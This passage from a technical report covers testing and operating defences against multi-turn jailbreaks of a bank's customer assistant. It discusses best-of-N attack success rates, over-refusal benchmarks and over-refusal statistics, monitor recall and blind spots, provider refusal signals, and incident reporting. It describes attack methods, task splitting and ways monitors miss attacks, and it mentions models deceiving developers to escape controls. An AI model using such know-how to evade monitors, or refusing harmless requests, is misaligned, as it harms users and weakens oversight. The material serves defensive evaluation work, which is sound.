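| 2% for every goal | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 4% for half of the goals, 0% for the rest | 2% | 17% | 44% |
| 20% for a tenth of the goals, 0% for the rest | 2% | 9% | 10% |

An average rate from single attempts can't distinguish these cases, so the bank has to try each goal several times. The remedy also depends on the case, since the first is a general weakness, while in the last the bank should find out what is special about a few goals.

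Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the variation between goals to predict success at larger budgets. If *n* attempts per goal reach a share *s* of the goals, the predicted share after *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *s*) × (*n*/*N*)<sup>*α*</sup>.

The exponent *α* comes from fitting a curve to the number of successes on each goal. Suppose 20 attempts per goal reach 30% of the goals. The formula then predicts 72% after 200 attempts if *α* is 0.4, but only 44% if it is 0.1. A larger *α* therefore means that extra attempts help the attacker more. (A remark in the paper says the reverse, which contradicts the formula.)

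Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts on each of 159 goals to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each goal's observed rate is its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. It underestimates the risk because it treats a goal with no success in 100 attempts as impossible to reach.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a simple attack that makes random changes to the text did worse than a trained one on the first attempt. It overtook the trained attack by the 15th, and after 1,000 attempts it had reached 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for the trained attack. These attempts were all independent, so an attacker who learns from each blocked attempt may do better than the formula predicts.

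### What no successes can prove

If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so a test with no successes rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. To show that such an attacker would succeed at most 5% of the time, the bank would need about 2,900 independent trials without a success. The judge's errors weaken the evidence further. If the judge recognises only 60% of leaks, 300 trials with no detected leak are still consistent with a true leak rate as high as about 1.7%.

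Repeated trials on one goal are rarely independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which treat a group of perfectly correlated results as a single observation. Suppose the 300 trials are ten attempts on each of 30 goals. If all ten attempts on a goal always have the same outcome, there are only 30 independent observations, and the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. If the correlation between attempts on the same goal is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 55, independent trials, and the limit is about 5%.

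*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) gives a real example from a test of physical components. The test found no false signals on 20 components, which is consistent with a false-signal rate of up to 13.9%. Counting the 54 combinations of component and operating condition instead lowers that limit to 5.4%, but the paper bases its verdict on the 20 components.

Adding goals usually helps more than repeating them, as with conversations in a replay test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) gives a calculated margin of error of 12.9 percentage points for 60 sensitive questions with one trial each, compared with 19.4 points for ten questions with ten trials each, even though the latter required more conversations.

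The bank still needs some repeated runs to find the goals on which the model fails only occasionally. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that failure estimates for a prompt settle after about 20 to 50 samples. But an estimate that settles at zero doesn't show that the model is safe on a goal. If the model has a 1% chance of failing on each attempt, 50 attempts will produce no failures about 60% of the time.

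### Public tests for over-refusal

A mitigation can pass every attack test by blocking everyone, so the bank also has to test it on harmless requests. The usual public benchmarks are XSTest and OR-Bench. Both contain harmless prompts that look dangerous, with 250 handwritten ones in XSTest and 80,000 in OR-Bench (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *RefusalBench*).

Jordan tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public sets in August 2026 and found the classic over-refusal benchmarks close to saturated, with current models answering nearly all of the prompts. A good score on those benchmarks is now weak evidence that a mitigation avoids blocking harmless requests. The filters around a model can also block such requests, so Jordan logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from the models' own refusals. The bank's results should also separate the two, since retraining the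 model won't fix a filter.

Scores are comparable only if they come from the same prompts and the same definition of refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 prompts from XSTest and 962 manually filtered prompts from OR-Bench, with a fixed revision of each dataset. It counts evasive answers as refusals. It then averages the results from the two benchmarks, and the average can hide a problem in one of them.

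Safety classifiers are unsuitable for counting refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that Llama Guard labels a refusal safe because the text itself is safe, even when the user should have received an answer. The paper instead searches for typical refusal phrases, a method that earlier work had found close to human judgement on XSTest.

RefusalBench, by Weidener and colleagues, tests a single subject, protein design, in more detail. Each of its 47 tasks has three versions, with a harmless, a borderline and a dual-use target (one that could also serve a weapon). In May 2026, the 19 models tested refused between less than 1% and about 95% of the 141 prompts. The overall refusal rate doesn't show how well a model distinguishes risky from harmless requests. Grok 4.20 ranked only seventh by overall refusals but had the largest gap between its refusal rates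 for dual-use and harmless prompts, at 78.7 percentage points. This gap is also an imperfect measure, because the dual-use prompts have a legitimate research purpose and some may deserve an answer.

Weidener and colleagues also used 15 prompts that any well-aligned model should refuse. Three models each refused in only one of 75 trials, so their low refusal rates on the main benchmark are weak evidence that they can tell harmless prompts from harmful ones. An over-refusal test needs such a control, but 15 prompts is a small sample. For models that refused every time, the published 95% interval for the refusal rate has a lower bound of 95.1%, but this assumes that the five repeats of each prompt are independent. If the repeats always agreed, the lower bound would be about 80%.

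In a test with 36 of the prompts, changing the system prompt moved the refusal rates of three models by 27 to 87 percentage points. The bank should therefore run every over-refusal test with its own system prompt and filters in place.

### Over-refusal in whole conversations

Earlier messages can change whether a model refuses a harmless request. In Jordan's study, all nine models complied less often with 60 opinion questions about institutions after a harmless opening question, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. The opening question did not have this effect on requests from public benchmarks, but an earlier refusal on an unrelated matter generally lowered compliance with those requests. One wrongful refusal may therefore lead to others, which a test that stops at the first would miss.

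*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses a benchmark called MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, to measure the refusal rate at each turn. The model receives at most its four latest answers along with the new prompt, so MS-XSB can't show what happens to a risk score that grows over a long conversation. The bank would need to test that with complete transcripts.

The hard negatives for the bank are conversations like the daughter's, in which an honest relative asks about access and gets a refusal. The main measure should be whether she completes her task, and how many extra messages or phone calls she needs. A polite answer that sends every relative to a branch might not count as a refusal in a benchmark, but it wouldn't help her complete her task.

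The bank should also measure how long harmless conversations last before the monitor wrongly blocks them. Suppose 1,000 harmless conversations all reach exchange 5, where the monitor blocks ten. Only 200 reach exchange 15, where it blocks another ten. The overall block rate is 2%, but a customer who needs 15 exchanges has about a 6% chance of being blocked (1 − 0.99 × 0.95). Reporting the share of conversations that pass each exchange unblocked, among those that reach it, would show this higher risk.

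The bank should also count blocked harmless conversations separately for each language and subject. To compare languages, it can translate the same conversations, ask native speakers to correct them, and compare the results in pairs. If the monitor blocks eight of 100 conversations only in Polish and two only in English, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the bank needs more conversations before drawing a conclusion. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* treats translations of one question as a cluster, so 100 conversations in ten languages are not 1,000 independent tests. Translations also miss some of the ways people write in their own language, so the set should include conversations originally written in each one. The bank could also compare conversations about powers of attorney, bereavement and disputed payments, since the average rate can be low even when the rate for one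 subject is high.

### Open testing tools

Several open tools automate parts of these tests:

| Tool | What it automates |
|---|---|
| PyRIT (Microsoft) | Single-turn and multi-turn attacks, including ones that a model writes, and scoring of the answers |
| garak (NVIDIA) | Large numbers of known attack prompts and checks for typical failures |
| Inspect (UK AI Security Institute) | Evaluations with the user's own data, tools and judges, and a log of each run |
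| Code by Ehghaghi and colleagues | Three kinds of single-prompt attack within a fixed budget, and the curve of success against computation |
| Code by Weidener and colleagues | Repeated runs of a frozen prompt set on many models, with several judges |
| Code by Shen and colleagues | Live multi-turn attacks with and without a monitor |

The three research teams published code with their 2026 papers, while PyRIT, garak and Inspect are general tools. The bank still has to supply its own goals, harmless conversations and definition of a leak, and check the judge against human labels.

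### Releasing the mitigation in stages

Simulated callers can't show how the bank's customers will react, so the bank should first run the monitor in shadow mode, without acting on its scores. It can then turn on the mitigation for a small random share of traffic, perhaps 5%, and compare the results with a control group of the same size.

If the bank assigned each chat to a group at random, a blocked customer could open another chat and end up in the control group. If it randomly assigned customer records instead, every conversation about the same account would stay in one group, even if the caller changed devices. Both groups should keep the bank's existing protections.

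Suppose 80% of customers normally complete their task. The bank needs about 25,000 chats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of one percentage point at the usual 5% significance level. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, each group would contain only two or three attacks. A trial of this size can therefore measure how much the mitigation hinders honest customers, but evidence that it stops attacks has to come mainly from the adaptive tests.

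The bank should write the rollback rule before the trial, when nobody has a result to defend. Once each group has 10,000 chats, the bank could return to shadow mode if any weekly review finds task completion at least two percentage points below the control group's. The margin of error at that size is about 1.1 points, so chance alone would rarely trigger the rule. A confirmed leak needs a different response, because removing the block would make the next leak easier. The bank could stop the assistant from disclosing any account data until the fault is fixed.

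### A regression set for model updates

A regression set is a fixed collection of test conversations that the bank reruns after each change. It should contain old attacks, hard negatives and every conversation the system has mishandled. The bank can compare each conversation's old and new results, as in the replay test, because ten new failures and ten fixes would leave the total unchanged.

Weidener and colleagues ran their frozen prompts on three successive versions of Claude Opus. The gap between refusal rates for dual-use and harmless prompts was 65% smaller for version 4.7 than for earlier versions, and version 4.7 was no better at detecting dual-use requests. An operator that assumed it would behave like the earlier versions could have missed the change.

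Providers sometimes update models without notice. Eight of the nine model names in Jordan's study did not refer to a fixed version, so repeating the study would test whatever the provider was serving at the time. The bank should therefore rerun the set on a schedule as well as after announced updates. It should also hide part of the set from the developers and replace that part regularly, because a team that tunes against the same conversations will eventually fit the mitigation to them.

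### Why fewer flags can be bad news

After the release, the number of flags may fall because attackers have given up or because they have learned to avoid the monitor. Suppose the bank has a million conversations a month, including 1,000 attacks, and its monitor flags 80% of attacks and 1% of harmless conversations.

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|
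| At release | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Half as many attacks | 400 | 9,995 | 10,395 |
| Same attacks, recall halved | 400 | 9,990 | 10,390 |

The two later totals are almost identical, although the monitor misses 100 attacks in one case and 600 in the other. A small change in harmless traffic would hide either effect. If the false-positive rate fell from 1% to 0.9%, flags would drop by about 1,000 with no change in attacks or detection.

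To tell the cases apart, the bank can send its own test attacks through the live system each week, using artificial customer records. If the monitor's recall on these falls from 80% to 40%, detection has worsened. If recall holds steady, real attackers may still have found a method that the test attacks don't include. So the bank should also have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged chats and check whether customers' fraud reports have fallen along with the flags.

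## Reporting findings to operators and users

After the tests, the bank's evidence about a single conversation is spread across the monitor's log, the replay results and the reviewers' notes. The staff who decide whether to change a filter or phone a customer need it in one record. The caller and the customer whose data was at risk each need a much shorter summary of what happened.

### One record for each event

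Suppose the bank's monitor withheld the answer in exchange 6. The record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Number 1042, exchanges 1 to 6; no other chats about this customer in the past 30 days |
| Time | 3 September, 14:02 to 14:11; answer withheld at 14:11 |
| Versions | Assistant 14, system prompt 6, monitor 3 |
| Policy | Account data only for the account holder or a registered helper |
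| Event | Request without a right to the data; caller's intent unknown; no disclosure in the delivered answers |
| Evidence | Refusal in exchange 4, claim in exchange 5, request and withheld answer in exchange 6 |
| Monitor score | 0.93, with a blocking threshold of 0.80 |
| Action | Withheld one answer; the delivery log confirms that no part of it reached the caller |
| Verification | 20 replays per arm with a simulated caller: 14 leaks without the monitor, 3 with it; reviewers checked all 40 |
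| Uncertainty | Drop of 55 percentage points, 95% interval 25 to 73, for this conversation only |
| Open questions | Did the caller send in a form that the bank lost? Did they also phone? |

The entry for the event separates what happened from what the caller intended. The register contains no form, so the caller had no right to the data. The caller could still have been an honest relative whose form was lost in the post. Reviewers can identify the evidence by reading the transcript or by replaying the conversation with some messages replaced. If they later change their minds, they should add a dated entry and keep the old one, because someone may already have acted on it.

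The safety alert in OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* is much shorter. It has nine fields, including the time, the model, the request and response concerned, and one of four categories. It has no score, monitor version or list of the turns that led to the alert. These alerts concern agents that may have misread their user's instructions, not users who attack a model. The field that records whether the system managed to register a block is still worth copying, though OpenAI warns that a registered block doesn't confirm that the response stopped.

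### "Blocked", "verified by replay" and "not verified"

A reader who sees "blocked" may assume that the attack failed and that the mitigation works. The bank can prevent this by giving each status its own standard wording:

| Status | Wording in the report |
|---|---|
| Blocked | "The monitor withheld the answer in exchange 6. We have not tested whether the caller could have obtained the data another way." |
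| Verified by replay | "The assistant leaked data in 14 of 20 replays without the monitor and in 3 of 20 with it. The monitor reduced leaks in this conversation but did not prevent them all." |
| Not verified | "We changed the monitor on 5 September. Nobody has yet tested whether the change prevents leaks." |

A test can also be inconclusive. If the mitigated replays had leaked 11 times instead of three, the drop would be 15 points, with a 95% interval from 14 points worse to 41 points better. The bank should then write "tested, effect unclear", because the result neither verifies the mitigation nor shows that it is useless.

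"Blocked" has several technical meanings. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* (September 2026), the company's monitor checks an agent's work asynchronously, so an action may already be complete when the monitor stops the conversation. Claude can begin to stream an answer before a classifier intervenes, and the sample refusal in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* contains the beginning of a reply. Amazon Bedrock, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that offers models from several developers, has a mode that logs a match but still delivers the answer, as Classmethod's *Detect Mode Is Now Available for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (in Japanese) demonstrates. In exchange 6, the first few words of the reply could include the account number, so the bank needs to log both what it delivered and the monitor's decision.

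An entry marked "verified" should also give the date and the version tested. When the bank moves to assistant version 15, the entry should read "verified for version 14, not yet tested on version 15" until someone repeats the replay.

### Refusal signals and guardrail traces

Each provider's interface reports an intervention differently:

| Provider | Signal to the operator | Reason provided | Documentation from |
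|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An error code; for some agent work, also an alert | An error code, or one of four broad categories for agents | September to November 2026 |
| Anthropic | A "refusal" stop reason in an otherwise successful response | The policy category and a short explanation | November 2026 |
| Microsoft Azure | Real-time filtering; an email about confirmed abuse | The finding, sent by email | July 2025 and May 2026 |
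| Amazon Bedrock | A field showing whether the guardrail intervened | An optional trace with the matched filter, confidence and text | August 2026 |

Operators can easily miss refusals by Anthropic's classifier. These arrive with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a dashboard that counts errors won't show them. Batch jobs also include refused requests among the successful results. Anthropic lists two other kinds of refusal. Failed input checks return a 400 error, and refusals by the model itself arrive as ordinary text. An operator that counts only one kind will underestimate how often customers are turned away.

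Anthropic advises operators to reset the conversation after a classifier refusal and retry the request on another Claude model. That may help honest users, but it complicates the record. Resetting can remove the turns that explain the refusal, so the application should save them first. If the second model answers, "blocked" would be the wrong status because the user still received an answer. The bank should record both models' responses under one event and judge the second as carefully as the first.

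Bedrock provides the most detailed trace. AWS's *Test your guardrail* lists separate results for the prompt and the answer, including forbidden topics, harmful content, particular words and personal data. For harmful content, the trace gives the filter's confidence and its strength setting. It also gives the number of characters checked and the total number, which can show that part of a long message was not checked. In streamed answers, the trace comes only with the last piece. AWS's *GuardrailAssessment* adds the guardrail's identity and version, and *GuardrailTraceAssessment* has a field for the reason for the action.

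Such a trace can contain sensitive data. It includes the text that matched a filter and the model's blocked output. At the bank, these could include the account details that the guardrail withheld, which anyone with access to the traces could then read. For many purposes, the security team needs only the action and the matched filters. AWS's *BedrockGuardrailDetails* shows how a finding in Amazon GuardDuty, a threat-detection service, can include only that information.

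An incident can occur without triggering an alert. OpenAI's agent monitor can stop a conversation in the Responses interface only if the application preserves context in one of three ways. Otherwise, it can only send alerts. It doesn't cover the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI also warns that alerts aren't a complete audit history.

More importantly for the bank, these providers mainly enforce their own policies. A classifier for biological or cyber risks isn't designed to flag a polite request for an account balance. Bedrock lets operators define topics and patterns to block, but a pattern for account numbers would also block customers' requests for their own numbers. The bank's event record therefore has to come mostly from its own monitor and register.

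### Safety identifiers and the risk to the whole operator

One customer's attack can threaten the service for everyone. Under the process OpenAI describes for GPT-5, repeated high-risk requests first produce an error and a warning email to the organisation. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

An operator can reduce this risk by sending a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, with every request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the username or email address so that OpenAI doesn't receive it. But a plain hash is weak protection, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches. A random customer code, stored only at the bank, would be safer.

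Whether an operator can get a user's access restored depends on which OpenAI check blocked it. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily revoke one user's access after human review and warnings, and the operator can ask support to restore it before a seven-day period ends. For a high-confidence violation under the general checks, OpenAI blocks the identifier completely and says it can't currently unblock it. If the bank later finds that the customer was innocent, it has no documented way to restore that identifier. Giving the customer a new one could look like the evasion that OpenAI asks operators to prevent, so the bank should contact OpenAI first.

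Microsoft and AWS contact the operator rather than the end user. As of July 2025, Microsoft emailed Azure customers when it had confirmed abuse, and usually gave them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access, unless the abuse was severe or recurring. According to the November 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may email the account's contact address to ask how the customer uses Bedrock, and may suspend a customer who doesn't reply. A bank whose contact address belongs to a former employee could lose its assistant because nobody read the message. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the entire API account, so the bank would have to trace the violations to individual callers itself.

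### Severity and repeated alerts

The bank should base a finding's severity on the harm done and the harm still possible. A monitor score is a poor measure of severity because a clumsy attempt that failed may score 0.99, while an attack that caused a leak may score only 0.60.

| Level | Example at the bank | First response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One withheld answer, nothing disclosed | Include in the weekly review |
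| 2 | Repeated attempts on one customer, or a new method that worked in a test | Investigate the same day |
| 3 | Confirmed disclosure of one customer's data | Protect the account and begin the data-breach procedure at once |
| 4 | A method that works on any customer's account | Stop the assistant from disclosing account data |

If a caller triggers 25 alerts across three conversations about the same woman, the operator should see one incident that includes all three conversations and all 25 alerts. The bank can group alerts first by conversation and then by customer record. It can also link incidents that use the same method, but this is less certain because different callers may have learned the method from the same source. Providers may deliver the same notification more than once, so the bank's software should remove duplicates by alert number before counting.

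A group of alerts should have the severity of its worst event. Otherwise, 24 successful blocks could hide one leak. The individual alerts should stay available, because a reviewer may later find that two callers were grouped by mistake.

### The figures an operator needs

Suppose the bank has 200,000 conversations in a month. Its monitor flags 1,240, and reviewers find that 150 of those are attacks. They also read a random sample of 4,000 conversations that the monitor didn't flag and find one attack. The bank blocked 400 of the flagged conversations, of which 130 were attacks. The summary could look like this:

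| Figure | Result | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks found by the monitor | 150 | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |
| Attacks missed | About 50 | 95% interval from 1 to 277 |
| Recall | 75% | Between about 35% and 99% |
| Harmless conversations blocked | 270, or 0.14% of harmless conversations | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |
| Blocks that were mistaken | 270 of 400, or 67.5% | Depends on the reviewers' judgement |
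| Change after the mitigation | Unsafe outcomes down from 42% to 15% in 200 replayed attacks | Drop of 20 to 34 points |

The estimate of missed attacks is so wide because it rests on one conversation. A summary that gave only "75% recall" would hide this. The bank should report both figures for false blocks, because 0.14% looks negligible even though most of the people blocked were honest.

The last line comes from the earlier replay of 200 attacks. If a model judged the answers, the bank should widen the interval to account for the judge's errors. The bank should also note that the replay covered only known attacks.

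AWS suggests that operators watch for a rise in attempts to retrieve sensitive information, as this may mean that a user is looking for data they have no right to. A rise is worth investigating, but it could also follow a new banking service or a more sensitive filter. The summary should therefore mark every date the bank changed the assistant, the monitor or its threshold.

### What to tell a blocked user

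Users can easily mistake a safety check for an accusation. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* (July 2026) explains that a notice about an additional check doesn't by itself mean that the user broke the company's rules. If the check passes, the answer continues after a delay. If a clearly harmless request keeps getting blocked, the user can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request number and a short description without sensitive data.

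The daughter in the bank example needs less explanation and a clearer next step. The assistant could write: "I can't discuss this account until we've confirmed you're registered to help with it. A branch can check this, or you can phone the number on the back of your bank card. This message doesn't mean you've done anything wrong." A reference number would let staff find the event record without asking her to repeat the conversation.

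This message states the rule, which the bank can publish anyway, and a fraudster who reads it still needs a registered form. If the bank instead explained that the claim in exchange 5 had contradicted the question in exchange 2, the fraudster would learn which mistake to avoid next time, and the daughter would learn little that could help her. Saying "No form exists for this customer" would be worse, because it would reveal something about the elderly woman's account to a stranger.

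The bank can estimate how much risk a more detailed explanation is worth. In the monthly example, it blocked 270 harmless conversations and 130 attacks. If each mistaken block costs £20, a perfect explanation could save at most £5,400. If each successful attack costs £2,000, 2.7 attacks would cancel that saving, so the explanation loses money if it helps more than about 2% of the 130 blocked attackers succeed. This calculation leaves out the unfairness of blocking people without giving them a useful reason, so it supports choosing the details carefully rather than giving no explanation.

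A vague reason can also cause problems. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a software developer complains about a warning received while using the coding assistant Codex. The reply to the developer's appeal reportedly named neither the prompt that triggered the warning nor the relevant policy, so the developer didn't know what to change. One complaint doesn't show how common this is, but the developer's examples, such as building account management and data exports, are ordinary work that someone who fears another warning may avoid unnecessarily.

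The conflict is much weaker when the system flags the agent's behavior rather than the user's. If OpenAI's monitor pauses an agent in ChatGPT because the agent may have misread its instructions, the user can open the findings and read a full explanation, according to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* (September 2026). Where the option is available, the user can then let the work continue. On mobile devices, and for requests whose content OpenAI doesn't retain, the conversation may end without a detailed explanation.

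### Suspensions and appeals

A notice of suspension should state what access the person has lost, for how long, which general rule the decision is based on, and how to appeal. A bank that suspends a customer from its chat should also make clear that the customer's bank account remains open.

Developers differ in how much they promise. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, says the company "may" notify users with details and reasons, and will reverse an action after a successful appeal. Its help page distinguishes warnings, temporary suspensions and permanent closures, and asks people to appeal through the link in the email about the decision they want reviewed. Banned Claude users have to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's appeal form. They can still delete the account and usually export their data. Users whose own accounts are in good standing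 but whose organisation is on hold can request a separate review of that decision.

These routes are of little use to the bank's customers, who usually have no account with the model's developer and may not know which developer the bank uses. They need to appeal to the bank, preferably through a person rather than the assistant that blocked them. OpenAI likewise recommends that operators give users an easily available way to report problems and have a person monitor it.

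Someone other than the person who imposed the suspension should decide the appeal, and should check the register as well as the transcript. If the daughter's form is found, the bank should restore her access, correct the event record and add the conversation to its regression set. If the appeal fails, the bank can confirm the rule and the decision without revealing the monitor's score or the turns that influenced it most.

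### The customer whose data leaked

The person most affected by a leak may never have used the assistant. If exchange 6 had reached the caller, the elderly woman would need to know what data the bank disclosed and when, what the bank has done, and how she can protect herself. The bank should contact her through the phone number or address it already held, because the caller may have changed her details or live with her. She doesn't need the full transcript, which could contain another person's data.

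Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, such an unauthorised disclosure is a personal data breach. The bank must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to the woman is high, the bank must also inform her without undue delay. The bank can send the authority missing information later, so it need not wait for the replay results. If the monitor withheld the whole answer, there was probably no breach, but it may still be wise to warn the woman when someone is clearly trying to get into her account.

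### When the developer must report an incident

Under the main laws on advanced AI models, whether a successful jailbreak must be reported depends on its consequences. The duty to report falls on the model's developer, so an operator such as the bank would not have to report under these laws unless it also developed the model.

| Law | Event | Report to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
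| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

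- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to escape controls, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

A jailbreak is most likely to qualify under the second kind. The law defines catastrophic risk as requiring a threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A multi-turn attack that helped someone release a chemical weapon could meet that threshold, but the bank leak is far below it. The fourth kind covers a model deceiving its developer, so it doesn't fit a jailbreak, in which the user deceives the model. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority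 within 24 hours.

New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's definitions closely, so an ordinary jailbreak would not qualify there either. The main difference for a developer is the much shorter deadline.

The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers that have signed the code of practice send a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for most other cases.

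Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so the leak at the bank could arguably count. But the model's developer would first have to learn of it, and the link to the model is weak, since the bank let its assistant open customer records without checking the register. The bank should still tell the developer if the method might work elsewhere, because a developer can't recognise a pattern across many operators if each keeps its own case private.

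Some findings should also go to the police, regardless of what these laws require. OpenAI investigates signs of serious real-world harm and refers some cases to law enforcement. The bank would normally report a confirmed fraud too, and would send the original log rather than a model's summary.

### Keeping and reading transcripts

A reviewer can check a block only if the transcript still exists. Under zero data retention, the provider stores neither prompts nor answers, which protects privacy but limits what the provider can explain. OpenAI's safety alerts, for example, give no reason for requests made under this arrangement. An operator that chooses it has to keep its own evidence.

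Data retention rules changed several times in 2026. In June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described fully automated checks, with no stored prompts and no human review. From 9 June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required data from its most capable models to be kept for 30 days on every platform. Anthropic would then delete the data automatically unless a safety investigation or the law required keeping it longer.

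CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported a reversal less than three months later, but the requirement still applied to some customers. In August, The Stack had reported plans for automated monitoring on customer-controlled infrastructure and expected the 30-day rule to remain. By November, according to AWS, customers eligible for a special programme had zero retention until the end of 2026, while Bedrock stored all other traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days.

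AWS's documentation for the European Sovereign Cloud limits human review to flagged traffic, but AWS's *Data retention* allows human review of any request to these models. A bank should ask AWS which rule applies to its region. According to both sources, AWS doesn't pass the content to the model's developer.

Microsoft's limits on access are a good model for the bank's reviewers. As of May 2026, Microsoft employees could read a stored Azure prompt only if the system had flagged it or it was part of a suspicious pattern. They had to look up individual requests by number, from secured computers, with a manager's approval each time. How long Azure keeps the data is less clear. Singh (2025), a Microsoft moderator, gave a limit of 30 days in reply to a customer who had noticed that the official page had no figure. The May 2026 version of the page has none either.

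The bank should keep flagged chats for at least as long as customers can appeal. If it deletes them after 30 days but allows appeals for 60, someone reviewing a late appeal would have a score but no conversation to read. The bank could still delete ordinary chats after 30 days. Once the appeal period ends, it may need only the event record for a flagged chat, without the customer's name or exact messages.

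### Public reports of misuse

Developers also publish enforcement figures. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*, the company banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned 1,000 bans. About 3% of appeals succeeded, reversing about 0.14% of bans.

Neither percentage is the rate of mistaken bans, because many honest users may not appeal and some appeals may concern earlier bans. If only one in ten wrongly banned users appealed and all of those appeals succeeded, there would have been about 10,000 mistaken bans, or 1.4%. Anthropic's 690,000 bans also cover different offences, such as opening an account in an unsupported country, so we can't use the total to estimate how common multi-turn attacks are.

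Reports on individual cases are more useful for improving a monitor. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign of 2025, for example, alerted other companies to task splitting, although it left out how the attackers used different identities. Publishing the exact prompts would help imitators, but a developer can describe the sequence in general terms, name the control that failed and say whether it has tested the fix. Other operators could then build a similar attack from artificial data and run it against their own systems.
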